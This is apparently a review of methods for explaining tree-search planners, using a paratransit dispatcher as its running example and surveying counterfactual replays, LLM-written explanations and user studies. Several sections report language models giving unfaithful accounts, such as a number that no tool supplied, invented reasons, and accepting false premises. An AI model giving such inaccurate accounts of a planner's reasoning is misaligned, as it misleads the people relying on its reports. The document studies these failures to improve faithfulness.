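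With "search together", the program asks the questions. It searches until it has visited some future position a set number of times, which suggests that the position matters. Then it pauses, shows the player the position and its preliminary view, and asks whether the player has a strong intuition about what to do. If so, the answer becomes a rule for the rest of the search. One version interrupts only when the program can't easily decide for itself. The program might ask a dispatcher, "If the hospital calls next, would you send Green?"

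Baier and Kaisers treat all these answers as hard constraints, so the search can't overrule them even if they turn out to be wrong. Each one also applies to a single position, so a player can't tell the program to recapture whenever a certain knight is taken. Baier and Kaisers leave softer guidance for future work, along with assumptions about chance events, which a dispatcher would need most.

Hard constraints are a poor fit for rumours. Suppose the dispatcher has heard that the bridge on Blue's route may close this afternoon, and two searches give these results:

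| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Green | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A program that treated the closure as certain would recommend Green by a wide margin, and one that ignored it would recommend Blue. If q is the probability of a closure, Blue is worth 0.62 − 0.32q and Green is worth 0.58 − 0.01q. They are equal when q is about 0.13. The dispatcher can judge the chance of a closure better than the planner can, so the most useful answer is "Send Green if you think there is more than about a one in eight chance that the bridge will close."

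"What if the bridge closes?" also has two meanings. The dispatcher may want to know what to do given that it will close, in which case the planner should search again with the bridge closed and route every vehicle around it. Or the dispatcher may want to know how well the present plan would handle an unexpected closure, in which case the simulated drivers must set off as if the bridge were open and find out later that it is closed. A program that runs only the first kind of search will make the plan look more robust than it is, because its simulated drivers know about the closure in advance.

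LogiEx, a 2026 explainer for transit planning that Lu and colleagues discuss as a forerunner of their own, lets users ask conditional questions in ordinary language. Each question triggers a new search under the conditions it describes. The developers call this Human-Guided Search and intend it to let people steer the planning as well as observe it. In a sample exchange, a transit engineer asks whether vehicle 2 is still the best choice if there is congestion. LogiEx answers that it is, because it "most effectively meets long-term timing requirements" compared with the alternatives.

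The engineer can't tell from this reply what the system took "congestion" to mean. It could mean five extra minutes on one road or half speed across the city, and the best vehicle might depend on which meaning the system used. The reply also doesn't show how far vehicle 2's lead shrank. A better reply would begin by restating the assumption, for example "With all journeys downtown taking 50% longer from three to six o'clock", so that the engineer could correct it.

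### Replanning with the user's constraint

Krarup and colleagues' method has the planner replan under a constraint taken from the user's question. The program shows the old and new plans side by side, and the user can then add another constraint, go back to an earlier version, or stop.

Their running example is a warehouse in which two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves. In the original plan, which takes 20.003 time units, Jerry delivers both pallets, although Tom passes the shelf where the second one is waiting. A user asks why Tom doesn't load that pallet. The program gives the loading action an extra effect, a marker that records that Tom has done it, and adds the marker to the goal, so any successful plan must have Tom load the pallet. The new plan takes 23.502 units, about 3.5 longer than the original.

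A plan can satisfy the constraint without answering the user's question. When a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner produces a longer plan in which Tom sets up the shelf but never uses it, and the rest is almost unchanged. The user doesn't learn whether shelf 4 could be useful. Similarly, a dispatcher who asked why Red doesn't stop at the clinic might receive a plan in which Red stops there and picks nobody up. Krarup and colleagues suggest further constraints that would make the new action contribute to the goal.

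Any plan that obeys the added constraint is also a valid plan for the original problem, so the constraint can't make the best possible plan better. If the planner always found the best plan, every "what if" of this kind would lead to a plan that was as good as the original or worse.

Adding the constraint from a "what if?" question can lead the planner to a better plan. Krarup and colleagues generated questions at random for 12 standard planning problems. On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were shorter than the originals. In one case the plan's length fell from 256 by about 85, or a third, although the question wasn't aimed at any visible weakness. The constraint had steered the planner away from an unproductive part of the search. When a problem is hard, a user who suspects that a plan could be better therefore has a good chance of being right.

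The planner also failed to find a plan for 86 of the 840 constrained problems in the time allowed. The program should report this as "no plan found", because a plan may well exist. Accumulating constraints from successive questions caused less trouble than one might expect. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to 12 random constraints to each of 30 problems, and the planner could still solve 20 of them with all 12 in place. People in their user study asked an average of about five questions.

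The same reasoning applies to MCTS, except that its estimates also vary by chance. If the dispatcher forbids an action and the planner's estimate goes up, either the first search missed a better plan or the difference is sampling noise. A larger search can show which. But this holds only for constraints on the planner's own choices. When the user changes an assumption about the world, such as the weather or the number of callers, the best achievable result can move in either direction, so an improvement doesn't indicate a mistake in the first search.

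### "What if I had sent Red?"

By half past three, the dispatcher knows about the 3:10 call from the suburb that made Blue's passenger late. If the planner now simulates Red from ten o'clock, it will sample new callers, and most of the simulated afternoons won't include that call. The result shows how Red does on afternoons that start like this one, but the dispatcher asked about this particular afternoon.

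Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, set out the difference formally. They write each outcome as a function of the action, the situation and a hidden random quantity U, which stands for luck. A forward-looking prediction draws a new U. A counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Work out which values of U are consistent with what actually happened.
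2. Change the action.
3. Run the model forward with those same values of U.

A replay can keep some of the luck the same. People presumably phone for rides whichever vehicle went out at ten, so the replay can use the real list of callers, and it can use recorded traffic too. The planner must make its later choices in the replay without access to later calls, or Red will benefit from hindsight. Since each of those choices comes from a new random search, the program should run the replay several times.

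Other chance outcomes were never observed. Nobody drove Red's route with this passenger on board, so there is no record of how long the passenger would have taken to get into the van or whether Red would have got stuck behind a delivery truck. The planner's model contains probabilities for such things, but these don't determine what would have happened on a particular day.

In the running example, everyone is on time on 62% of afternoons with Blue and, after the extra search, 56% with Red. The planner's averages don't determine how likely it is that everyone would have been on time with Red on an afternoon when somebody was late with Blue. The probability is 56% if the two vehicles' luck is unrelated, zero if Red's good afternoons all fall among Blue's good ones, and 100% if Red would have succeeded on every afternoon when Blue failed.

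Epidemiologists often deal with this by assuming monotonicity, which here means that if Blue is the better vehicle on average, Red would never succeed on an afternoon when Blue would fail. The answer is then zero, and the dispatcher has nothing to regret. This assumption may be reasonable for a water filter that never makes anyone ill, but it is hard to believe for two vans on different roads.

### The same probabilities, different pasts

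With more than two outcomes there is even more room for disagreement. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four, which could stand for a passenger's arrival:

| | Early | On time | A little late | Very late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With Blue | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| With Red | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose Blue took the passenger, who arrived on time. One way to simulate the outcome is to lay the four probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and use a random number U to pick one. With Blue, "on time" covers 0.25 to 0.5, so U must have been in that range. With Red, "early" has zero probability and "on time" covers 0 to 0.25, so the range from 0.25 to 0.5 falls within "a little late". By this method, the passenger would certainly have been a little late with Red.

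But the order of the outcomes was arbitrary. If the programmer had put "very late" before "a little late", the same range would belong to "very late", and the program would give that answer with the same certainty. Both versions produce the same frequencies in forward simulation, so no amount of data about arrivals could show which is right. Somebody would have to send both vehicles on the same afternoon, with the same chance events, to find out.

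Oberst and Sontag suggest a rule, called counterfactual stability, to exclude the strangest answers. Changing the action may change the outcome from i to j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. Switching from Blue to Red leaves "on time" at 25% and lowers "a little late" from 30% to 25%. It would be odd if this switch made an on-time arrival a little late, and the rule forbids it. "Very late" is two and a half times as likely with Red, so an on-time arrival could still become a very late one.

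Their Gumbel-Max model obeys this rule. For every possible outcome j, it draws a random number gⱼ from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. The outcome that occurs is the one with the highest value of

log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is the outcome's probability. For a counterfactual, the program samples sets of g values that would have produced the real outcome, keeps them, and puts in the probabilities for the other action. In the example, the passenger would still have been on time with a probability of about 77%, and very late with a probability of about 23%. A fresh simulation of Red would have given 25% and 50%.

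The 77% depends on the Gumbel-Max model, which Oberst and Sontag say data can't confirm. Data can't confirm monotonicity or counterfactual stability either. A developer can check each vehicle's arrival probabilities against records and test whether callers behave as the model predicts. But someone has to choose an assumption about how one day's luck would have carried over to a different action.

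### Checking the replay against the records

A counterfactual also inherits any mistakes in the planner's model. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this in a simulation of intensive care for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From 1,000 patient histories produced by a nearly ideal treatment policy, they removed the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, learned a model from the remaining data, and used it to compute a new policy. The new policy was much worse than the original, but standard evaluation methods rated it better, and the average over the counterfactuals was just as optimistic.

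The individual cases were more revealing. The model predicted that about 10% of the patients had died but would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because glucose wasn't one of its inputs, and it had learned that patients with three normal vital signs usually go home once treatment stops. A doctor with the full chart would notice the error immediately.

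A dispatch office could use replays in the same way, by listing the afternoons on which Red would supposedly have prevented a late arrival and comparing them with the drivers' logs. If Red's route crossed a closed bridge on half of them, the office has found a fault in the model. For the dispatcher who only wants to know about today, an answer could read:

> With today's callers and traffic, everyone was on time in 15 of 20 replays with Red. Nobody drove Red's route with this passenger, so the replays rely on assumptions about how that journey would have gone. At ten o'clock, when nobody knew about the 3:10 call, the planner predicted that Blue would do better.

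## Can language models write explanations that are true to the search?

A dispatcher in a hurry might type, "Red's just round the corner, what's wrong with it?" A menu of ready-made questions wouldn't include that sentence, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can interpret it as "Why not Red?" and write a readable reply. However, a reply about the clinic can be just as readable even if the clinic played no part in the search.

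There are two main ways to base the reply on the search. In the first, code computes the evidence from the tree, and the language model only translates the question and words the answer. In the second, the language model reads the tree's statistics and interprets them itself.

### Letting code compute the evidence

An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, built an explainer for a paratransit planner in which the language model does none of the calculations. It answers a question about a decision in four steps:

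1. The language model matches the question to one of 26 types.
2. It translates the question into variables and a logical statement, guided by worked examples for that type.
3. Ordinary code evaluates the statement on the search tree.
4. The language model receives the question and the results, and writes the answer.

The evidence comes at three levels:

| Level | Where the evidence comes from | An example for the dispatcher |
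| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | A single node of the tree | When Blue is due at the passenger's door |
| Derived | Many nodes, at different depths or on different branches | How late the passenger is on average with Blue |
| Logic comparison | Calculations on two branches, compared using computation tree logic | Whether Red breaks a time window that Blue keeps |

For questions about how the planner works in general, the program instead looks up passages in about 3,000 words of background on paratransit, MCTS and the planner's rules.

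This arrangement protects the numbers from the language model's mistakes, but the programmer can still get them wrong. The derived level averages over all the relevant nodes, so it could repeat a mistake from the team's earlier explainer, which presented a share of the tree's states as if it were the chance of being late. The language model would then include the misleading figure in a clearly written explanation.

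An and colleagues wrote 620 test questions, each with the correct logic and a reference answer, and ran every question three times. They compared the explainer with language models working alone, using two automatic scores called FactCC and BERTScore:

| | FactCC @1 | FactCC @3 | BERTScore @1 | BERTScore @3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 25.8% | 34.6% | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama with the logic | 67.9% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 97.5% |
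| GPT-4o alone | 42.3% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT with the logic | 72.1% | 81.3% | 88.5% | 94.8% |

The paper doesn't define "@1" and "@3" or explain how the scores became percentages. All 16 percentages correspond to a whole number of questions out of 520, which would be 20 for each of the 26 types. So they are probably the shares of questions whose answers passed some threshold, perhaps with 100 background questions left out. "@3" probably means that at least one of three attempts passed. A dispatcher sees only one attempt, and at "@1" about three answers in ten failed FactCC even with the logic.

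The improvement over the plain models is large but hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't describe what input those models received. If their input left out the search tree, the results mainly show that a language model needs evidence, not that it needs logic to obtain that evidence. The GPT rows may also compare two different models, since the explainer uses GPT-4 according to the text.

### What the scores measure

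BERTScore compares an answer with a reference answer. It matches each word in one text with the word in the other that is closest in meaning in context, then averages the similarities. FactCC is a classifier that predicts whether a sentence is consistent with a source text. Its developers trained it on news articles and made false sentences by swapping names or numbers, among other changes.

Suppose the reference answer is "Blue is better because Red would reach the clinic late." The sentence "Red is better because Blue would reach the clinic late" would get a high BERTScore because it uses the same words, even though it recommends the wrong vehicle. FactCC is more likely to detect the swap, but neither score uses the search tree. If the search chose Blue because of roadworks, an answer citing Red's late arrival would score well on both, and a faithful answer would score badly.

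Another option is to have a second language model grade the answers. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. A model judge gave a comment on a chess move 4.9 out of 5, although two of the comment's three main claims were false, because the judge wasn't good enough at chess to detect the errors. The paper's method instead breaks each comment into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop", and has the judge check them with chess software. A dispatching program could check claims about seats, arrival times and shares of simulations in the same way.

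The evidence for LogiEx, the 2026 successor to An and colleagues' explainer, is similar. Its developers report improvements of up to 7.9 times on BERTScore and 1.6 times on FactCC. These numbers match the "@3" columns above, the first for Llama and the second for GPT. The BERTScore gain is so large mainly because Llama on its own passed that test on only 12% of questions.

The developers also ran user studies, in which practitioners who work with computer-controlled systems such as transit services preferred LogiEx's explanations to the other forms. That suggests the explanations are readable and seem helpful, but it doesn't show that they are true, since people in the SameGame study rated a deliberately deceptive explanation as more useful than any based on search statistics alone.

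One of LogiEx's sample replies shows why the difference matters. An engineer asks why the planner didn't choose vehicle 1, which is closer, and LogiEx answers that vehicle 2 could serve "up to 50% more trips". The reply doesn't explain what the 50% refers to or how likely it is. Like the 400% in the earlier explainer's answer, the figure is probably too large to describe the share of requests served.

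### Letting the language model read the tree

Lu and colleagues do without the logic, so that nobody has to write new templates for each task. Their explainer has five components:

- **A recorded tree.** The program saves every node's visit count, value estimate, available actions and outcomes.
- **Intent extraction.** A language model, Llama 3.3, works out what type of question the user is asking and which state, action or path it concerns.
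- **Answerability detection.** Hand-written rules, with a person involved, determine whether the tree contains enough evidence.
- **Targeted expansion.** If the evidence is too thin, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node.
- **Explanation generation.** The language model writes an answer from the question, the extracted intent and the statistics.

Lu and colleagues tested it on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent has to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. They wrote 21 questions and marked the correct interpretation of each. The language model identified the right type of question in 18 cases (85.7%), the right state in 20 and the right path in 19, but the right action in only 15 (71.4%). In dispatching, getting the action wrong could mean that someone asks about Red and the program collects evidence about Green. The answerability detector was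 right all 21 times, but it doesn't use a language model.

The researchers checked the finished explanations for key pieces of evidence: the agent's action, the action the user asked about and some information about risk. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check. With so few questions, the long-run pass rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 86%. The paper's text and table also give different counts for two of the checks. In the text, 15 answers mentioned the agent's action and 16 of 18 mentioned the one the user asked about, but the table lists 16 of 21 and 19 of 19.

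### One answer, taken apart

The paper prints one answer in full. A user asks why the agent chose Left at the current state, which is square 6 of the lake. The answer is that Left had the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits, and that the planner rejected Down and Right because of their high risk. It has several faults, and the keyword check would miss all of them:

| Fault | Criterion it breaks | Why the check misses it |
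| --- | --- | --- |
| Down's risk is 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next | Faithfulness: at most one of these can be Down's risk | Either figure counts as information about risk |
| Right is too risky at 60.0%, but Left's own risk is 58.4% | Relevance: the reason applies almost equally to Left | The check doesn't compare numbers |
| Up, the fourth possible move, never appears | Sufficiency: nothing establishes that Left beats Up | The check looks only for the agent's action and the one in the question |
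| Only Left has a visit count | Disclosure of uncertainty: the user can't tell how well the search tested the others | Visit counts aren't among the keywords |
| The user has to interpret "action 0", "state 6" and "−0.733" | Intelligibility | Technical terms count as evidence |

If 34.1% were correct, Down would be by far the safest of the three moves, and the argument for Left would fail. Lu and colleagues note that the answer is long and omits some actions, but they don't mention the conflicting risk figures.

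The answer also doesn't address what probably puzzled the user, which is that Left heads straight for a hole. On the game's standard four-by-four map, square 6 has a hole on each side. Left still makes sense because the ice is slippery. The agent is equally likely to move in the direction it chooses, slide to one side of it or slide to the other, so Left takes it into the hole, to the square above or to the square below, each with a probability of one third. Right leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

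If Lu and colleagues used this map, as their picture and sample questions suggest, Left's lead of −0.733 over −0.761 was only sampling noise. A good answer would have contained no statistics from the search:

> Left and Right are equally good here. There is a hole on each side, and the ice often makes the agent slide sideways. It falls into a hole one time in three if it heads left or right, and two times in three if it heads up or down.

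### Do stronger models do better?

These tests used Llama 3 and GPT-4-class models, which are now far behind the best. Ho, Adang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026). Their MCTS planner routes a simulated lunar rover that has 24 hours to drill at three sites and reach its destination. Scientists can ask about the plan in ordinary language. To answer, the language model can rerun the planner under new conditions, estimate the risk of finishing late, and look up mission documents, the planner's code and its results. Its instructions forbid technical terms such as "value estimates" and any factual claim that doesn't come from a tool or the question.

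The researchers tried four versions on 115 questions and measured what share of the factual claims the planner's data supported. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| What the language model had | Supported claims |
| --- | --- |
| The question only | 26.7% |
| The question and the instructions | 56.1% |
| Instructions and planning tools | 72.6% |
| Instructions, tools, documents, code and saved results | 90.9% |

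The first row is a weak baseline, because a model that has no information about the plan can only guess. The instructions probably helped in the second row by making the model decline to answer. With the instructions, it chose correctly between answering, refusing and asking for clarification in only 33.7% of cases, compared with 78.0% without them.

Even at 90.9%, many answers could contain errors. The paper's summary describes this figure as a share of responses, but the method section defines it as a share of claims. If it is a share of claims and errors are independent, an answer with five claims would be entirely correct only about 62% of the time.

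The figure for Opus 4.8 was 65.3%, but GPT-5.4 judged that test and its verdicts are unusable. Ho and colleagues compared both judges with their own labels for 50 responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.4 scored −0.095. Opus, which judged GPT-5.4's answers, scored 0.621, just above the researchers' cut-off of 0.6.

Judging by the answers, the mistake to expect is an unsupported number. When someone asked how much time the plan left to spare, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Opus added a breakdown by stage, including a figure of 1.4 hours that no tool had supplied. A program could catch this by checking every number against the computed evidence before the user sees the answer.

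Invented reasons are harder to catch. The rover assistant handled factual lookups and requests for new plans consistently when the researchers reworded them, but its explanations in answer to "why" and "how" questions were inconsistent. Asked how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty about it, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes claimed that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. The answers that failed were about planner behavior that the documents don't explain. In Chattanooga, the documents could easily fail to explain the rule of thumb that cuts the options down to ten.

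### Questions with a false premise

A language model can also go wrong by accepting a false assumption in the user's question. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) gives an example from course planning. A user asks why a programming course isn't in semester 3, and a language model replies that putting it there would break prerequisite rules. The course could in fact go there, but the model accepted the question's implication that it couldn't. A dispatcher who asks "Why can't Red do it?" could likewise get a convincing reason even when Red can. The paper's remedy is to have a solver compute the reasons first and the language model put them into words.

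In *TRACE-CS*, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) compared their system with GPT-4.1 on 550 "why" and "why not" questions about course schedules. Their system uses a logic solver to find a minimal set of rules that explains the schedule, and it was correct every time. GPT-4.1 was correct 54.1% of the time, although it had the schedule, the course descriptions and all the rules. Its accuracy fell from 62.0% for questions about one course to 46.5% for questions about six. Its explanations were also about twice as long as the system's, because it tended to list every rule that might apply.

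Expecting 100% from a dispatcher's planner is unrealistic, because a solver can prove that a course breaks a rule, while a search only estimates that Red is worse. But code should still establish first whether Red is impossible, worse, about equal or hardly explored, and only then should a language model write the sentence.

TRACE-CS also shows users its interpretation of their question and waits for them to confirm it. A dispatcher could read "You're asking why Red isn't taking this passenger. Is that right?" in a second, and would catch errors like those Lu and colleagues' explainer made in identifying actions.

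*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of a planner that people can question in their own words. Lay users often had trouble forming questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so the researchers added a language model that suggests relevant questions. Dispatchers given a free text box instead of a menu of questions might likewise end up choosing from a list of suggestions.

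### True facts, wrong emphasis

A language model must also select the facts that matter, even when all its facts are correct. In Hebbar and colleagues' chess tests, access to chess software cut GPT-5.4's rate of false claims from 22.0% to 9.2%, but its comments covered only 44% of the ideas that human experts considered important, the same as without the software. Other models did cover more of these ideas with the software. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rose from 45.3% to 58.3%. The highest coverage by any model was 60.9%.

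Newer models still struggle to find general reasons. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tests whether the ideas in an explanation help tell good positions from bad ones. When the researchers simply asked for an explanation of a chess engine's move, Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2%. A new method, BinProp, raised Fable's score to 29.6% and Sol's to 20.5%. Even a perfect score would not show that an explanation is faithful, because the test doesn't check whether the engine used the same ideas.

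We also have little reason to expect that more capable models will automatically give more faithful explanations. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) measures faithfulness by comparing the factors that drove a decision with those the explanation emphasizes. When language models explained their own decisions, faithfulness was largely unrelated to how accurate those decisions were. If a model is explaining a separate planner, somebody can give it the planner's records, but these help only if they contain the reason for the decision. A search tree may not, as the example of the clinic's closing time showed.

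### How much of the search survives in words?

Researchers can test whether a reader can recover the plan from a text, instead of scoring the text itself. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave language models a small tree of a chess engine's best moves and asked them to describe the strategy. Another player then used the description to solve a chess puzzle, and the engine estimated the chance of winning from the final position.

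When OpenAI's o3 was the player, its average chance of winning was 62% without help, 81% with a description by o3 and 85% with the tree itself. So the description conveyed most of the tree's useful information. Descriptions based only on general concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", usually helped little.

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 students on puzzles from a chess manual. The results depended on how the opponent played:

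| The students had | Opponent plays the engine's best reply | Opponent plays the most awkward of three replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No description | 45% | 44% |
| The manual's solution | 57% | 53% |
| A language model's description | 60% | 51% |

The differences between the two kinds of text are small, but they suggest that the language model described the expected line of play well and prepared readers less well for departures from it. That would be a serious weakness in dispatching, where there is rarely an expected line and the quality of a plan depends on how it handles different callers.

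The language model's descriptions also helped the o3 player more than they helped people when the opponent played awkward replies. Using a language model in place of dispatchers could therefore favour texts that work better for machines than for people.

### Using tree search to write the explanation

Some work combines MCTS with explanations but does not explain the choices MCTS makes. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, uses tree search to improve the text of explanations for decisions made by neural networks that learned to balance a pole on a cart or land a simulated spacecraft.

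The root of their tree is a first draft, and each branch leads to a revised version. A language model criticizes and rewrites a draft, and an evaluator, also a language model, scores the result. The UCT rule picks which draft to revise next, just as it picks which vehicle to simulate, and the program returns the best-scoring text. None of the nodes is a simulated future, so the tree contains no information about what would happen if the spacecraft fired a different engine.

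The search raised larger language models' soundness (here, logical consistency) by 23% and fidelity by 17% on average. For smaller models, further training on good explanations worked better, raising soundness by 58% and fidelity by 52%. Fidelity in this benchmark means agreement with feature attributions, so an explanation could get a perfect fidelity score for naming the spacecraft's tilt and speed without mentioning what the action was meant to achieve.

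The method could also polish drafts of an answer about Blue and Red, but it would bring back a familiar bias. A program that generates many drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to keep one that the evaluator overrated. If the evaluator scores confident prose higher, the search will favor it, and this evaluator awards extra points for fluency. Belouadah and colleagues also had people rate the explanations, and their ratings agreed closely with those of a language model acting as judge (a weighted kappa of 0.77). A dispatch office that used such a search would need a similar outside check, and it would also have to compare the winning draft with the planner's records, which the people in this benchmark did not need to do.

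## Do explanations help people decide better?

A dispatcher may like an explanation, understand the planner better because of it, or make a better decision with it, and each of these can happen without the others. Questionnaires are the easiest test to run, so researchers know more about which explanations people like than about which ones help.

### What 82 people thought of a paratransit explainer

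The survey by An and colleagues comes closest to the dispatcher's situation. Respondents read an introduction to paratransit and worked through five routing scenarios, the last two with more vehicles. In each scenario they saw the planner's choice and three explanations: a map with the vehicles and any broken rules, a drawing of the search tree, and written answers from the team's logic-based explainer. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether they understood it, found it satisfying, thought it complete, and could use it to judge how reliable the planner was.

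The written answers scored highest on average on all four points in every scenario. Their lead was largest on reliability, and people who knew nothing about MCTS favoured them most strongly. The lead also grew from the first scenario to the last. An and colleagues suggest that respondents learned to use the explainer, but the scenarios also got harder, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

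Respondents chose their questions from a menu. In the first three scenarios they mostly picked factual questions, such as whether the passenger would be late. In the last two, which had more vehicles, they picked "why not" questions much more often. This fits the idea that people want a contrast when they have an alternative in mind, since more vehicles mean more options that a person might have preferred. But the sample menu has a separate "why not" question for each vehicle the planner did not choose, so respondents may have picked these questions more often because the menu offered more of them.

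Respondents also rated the answers to each type of question:

| Type of question | Has enough detail | Contains irrelevant details | Shows how accurate the planner is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | 4.33 | 2.40 | 3.96 |
| "Why not?" | 4.28 | 2.50 | 3.98 |
| "What if?", with extra search | 4.35 | 2.64 | 4.08 |

According to the paper's text, people found the "why not" answers the most detailed, but their overall average was the lowest. They clearly led only in the third scenario, scoring 4.54 against 4.07 and 3.95. The overall differences are too small to mean much.

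The survey is limited as evidence about dispatchers. Most respondents were not dispatchers, and 73.1% knew something about public transport but were unfamiliar with paratransit. (The published percentages fit 67 people better than 82, so some respondents may have skipped the background questions.) The comparison was also uneven, because respondents were comparing a plain map with a map plus a written explainer they could question.

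The questionnaire's main weakness is that it did not ask anyone to accept or overrule a recommendation. One respondent praised an answer because "it clearly explains that vehicle 3 should be taken over vehicle 1." That shows the answer was convincing, but the survey could not show whether people would have noticed a bad recommendation. The large gain on reliability is especially worrying because misleading figures, such as the scores of 192 and 35 in the team's sample answers, may have made some respondents feel better able to judge the planner.

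### Ranking seven explanations of a lane change

Nashed and colleagues ran two preference studies online, each with about 200 people. In the first, participants watched three short clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip they ranked seven explanations of what the car had done by how well they felt each would help someone understand it. Four came from the team's own causal method, one for each kind of reason it can give, and three came from adapted versions of older methods. This was the result, from most to least preferred:

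1. Causal explanations that cite the present situation, level with causal explanations that cite likely later states
2. An older method that cites the present situation
3. Causal explanations that cite rewards, level with causal explanations that cite probabilities
4. Khan and colleagues' method, which cites rewards
5. An older method that cites probabilities

Within each kind of reason, people preferred the causal version. But the kind of reason also mattered, because people preferred the older method's descriptions of the situation to causal explanations about rewards or probabilities. A dispatcher would presumably also rather hear that Red already has two passengers on board than hear how the planner weighs lateness against driving.

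The preference for causal explanations may be partly due to their length. In the paper's example, the older method's only reason for a move to the right is that the car was in the left lane. The causal method adds that a collision was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. The second explanation is better, but it also contains three reasons instead of one, and the study didn't compare explanations of equal length.

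The second study tested whether preferences depend on a person's role. Half of the participants imagined being passengers with no control over the car. The others were drivers who could press a key to signal that they wanted to take over. Everyone rated single explanations on how necessary they were and how they affected trust and understanding. Drivers and passengers differed clearly only on explanations that cite later states, so the role seems to matter less than one might expect. How often people drove in real life made no detectable difference.

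Ratings of trust, understanding and necessity were positively correlated, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Explanations that improve understanding may also increase trust, or people who have just watched a short clip may form one general impression and report it three times. All the explanations in this study came from the team's own method, and no group went without explanations, so the ratings can't show how much an explanation adds. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported trust is a weak measure, and they leave tests of understanding and performance to later work.

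### Can people tell when a plan doesn't suit them?

Sukkerd and colleagues gave participants a task with a right answer. Participants imagined sending a robot through a building with a package. Each person received a list of prices that stood for their priorities, such as one dollar per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best available at those prices. The robot had planned with the same priorities in half of the scenarios and with different ones in the other half.

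The researchers recruited 106 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and dropped seven who gave invalid answers. The remaining 99 each judged three routes, for a total of 297 judgements. Everyone saw each route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty also saw explanations that compared the route with up to three alternatives and described what each alternative would gain and lose.

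The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper's discussion describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates it, because odds are not probabilities. The paper's regression implies these chances of a correct judgement for a typical person and question:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
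| The robot shares the person's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| The robot has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

The bottom left figure is the alarming one because people without explanations did slightly worse than chance on a question with only two possible answers. They tended to accept a plan that served somebody else's priorities. They were as confident in these cases as in the others, so they had no sense that something was wrong.

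Explanations also raised confidence, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. To check whether people had become surer of wrong answers, Sukkerd and colleagues scored each answer from −4 (confident and wrong) to 4 (confident and correct). Explanations raised the average score by 1.72 points, so confidence and correctness mostly improved together.

This is good evidence that an explanation can improve a judgement about a plan, but it doesn't show which part of the explanation helped. People without explanations had to find better routes themselves, while the others saw the best candidates with their costs. A bare list of alternatives might have helped just as much.

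Two conditions of the experiment would be hard to reproduce in a dispatch office. Participants had exact prices for everything they were supposed to care about, and could use a calculator. The robot's figures were also exact given its model, whereas MCTS would give estimates. If the estimate for Red is too low because MCTS rarely tried it, the same kind of comparison could make a dispatcher more confident in a mistake.

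### Working with a robot that is sometimes wrong

To find out whether explanations lead to appropriate reliance, researchers need a system that makes mistakes, such as the one built for *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016). (A POMDP is an MDP in which the planner can't observe the state directly and has to infer it from readings that may be wrong.) Participants searched eight buildings in each of three simulated missions. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it was killed and had to restart the mission.

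One robot was always right, and the other sometimes declared a dangerous building safe because its faulty camera missed armed gunmen. Each robot came in four versions. The first gave only its verdict, the second added readings from its chemical sensor and camera, and the third included a microphone reading too. The fourth gave its confidence, for example 78%, instead of sensor readings. The analysis covered 202 people, each of whom worked with one version of one robot.

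With the robot that was always right, the explanations had no significant effect. With the faulty one, some of them helped a great deal:

| What the faulty robot added to its verdict | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Verdicts followed | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 52.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 4.31 |
| Two sensor readings | 43.0% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 4.28 |
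| Three sensor readings | 93.7% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 6.07 |
| Its confidence | 97.0% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 6.15 |

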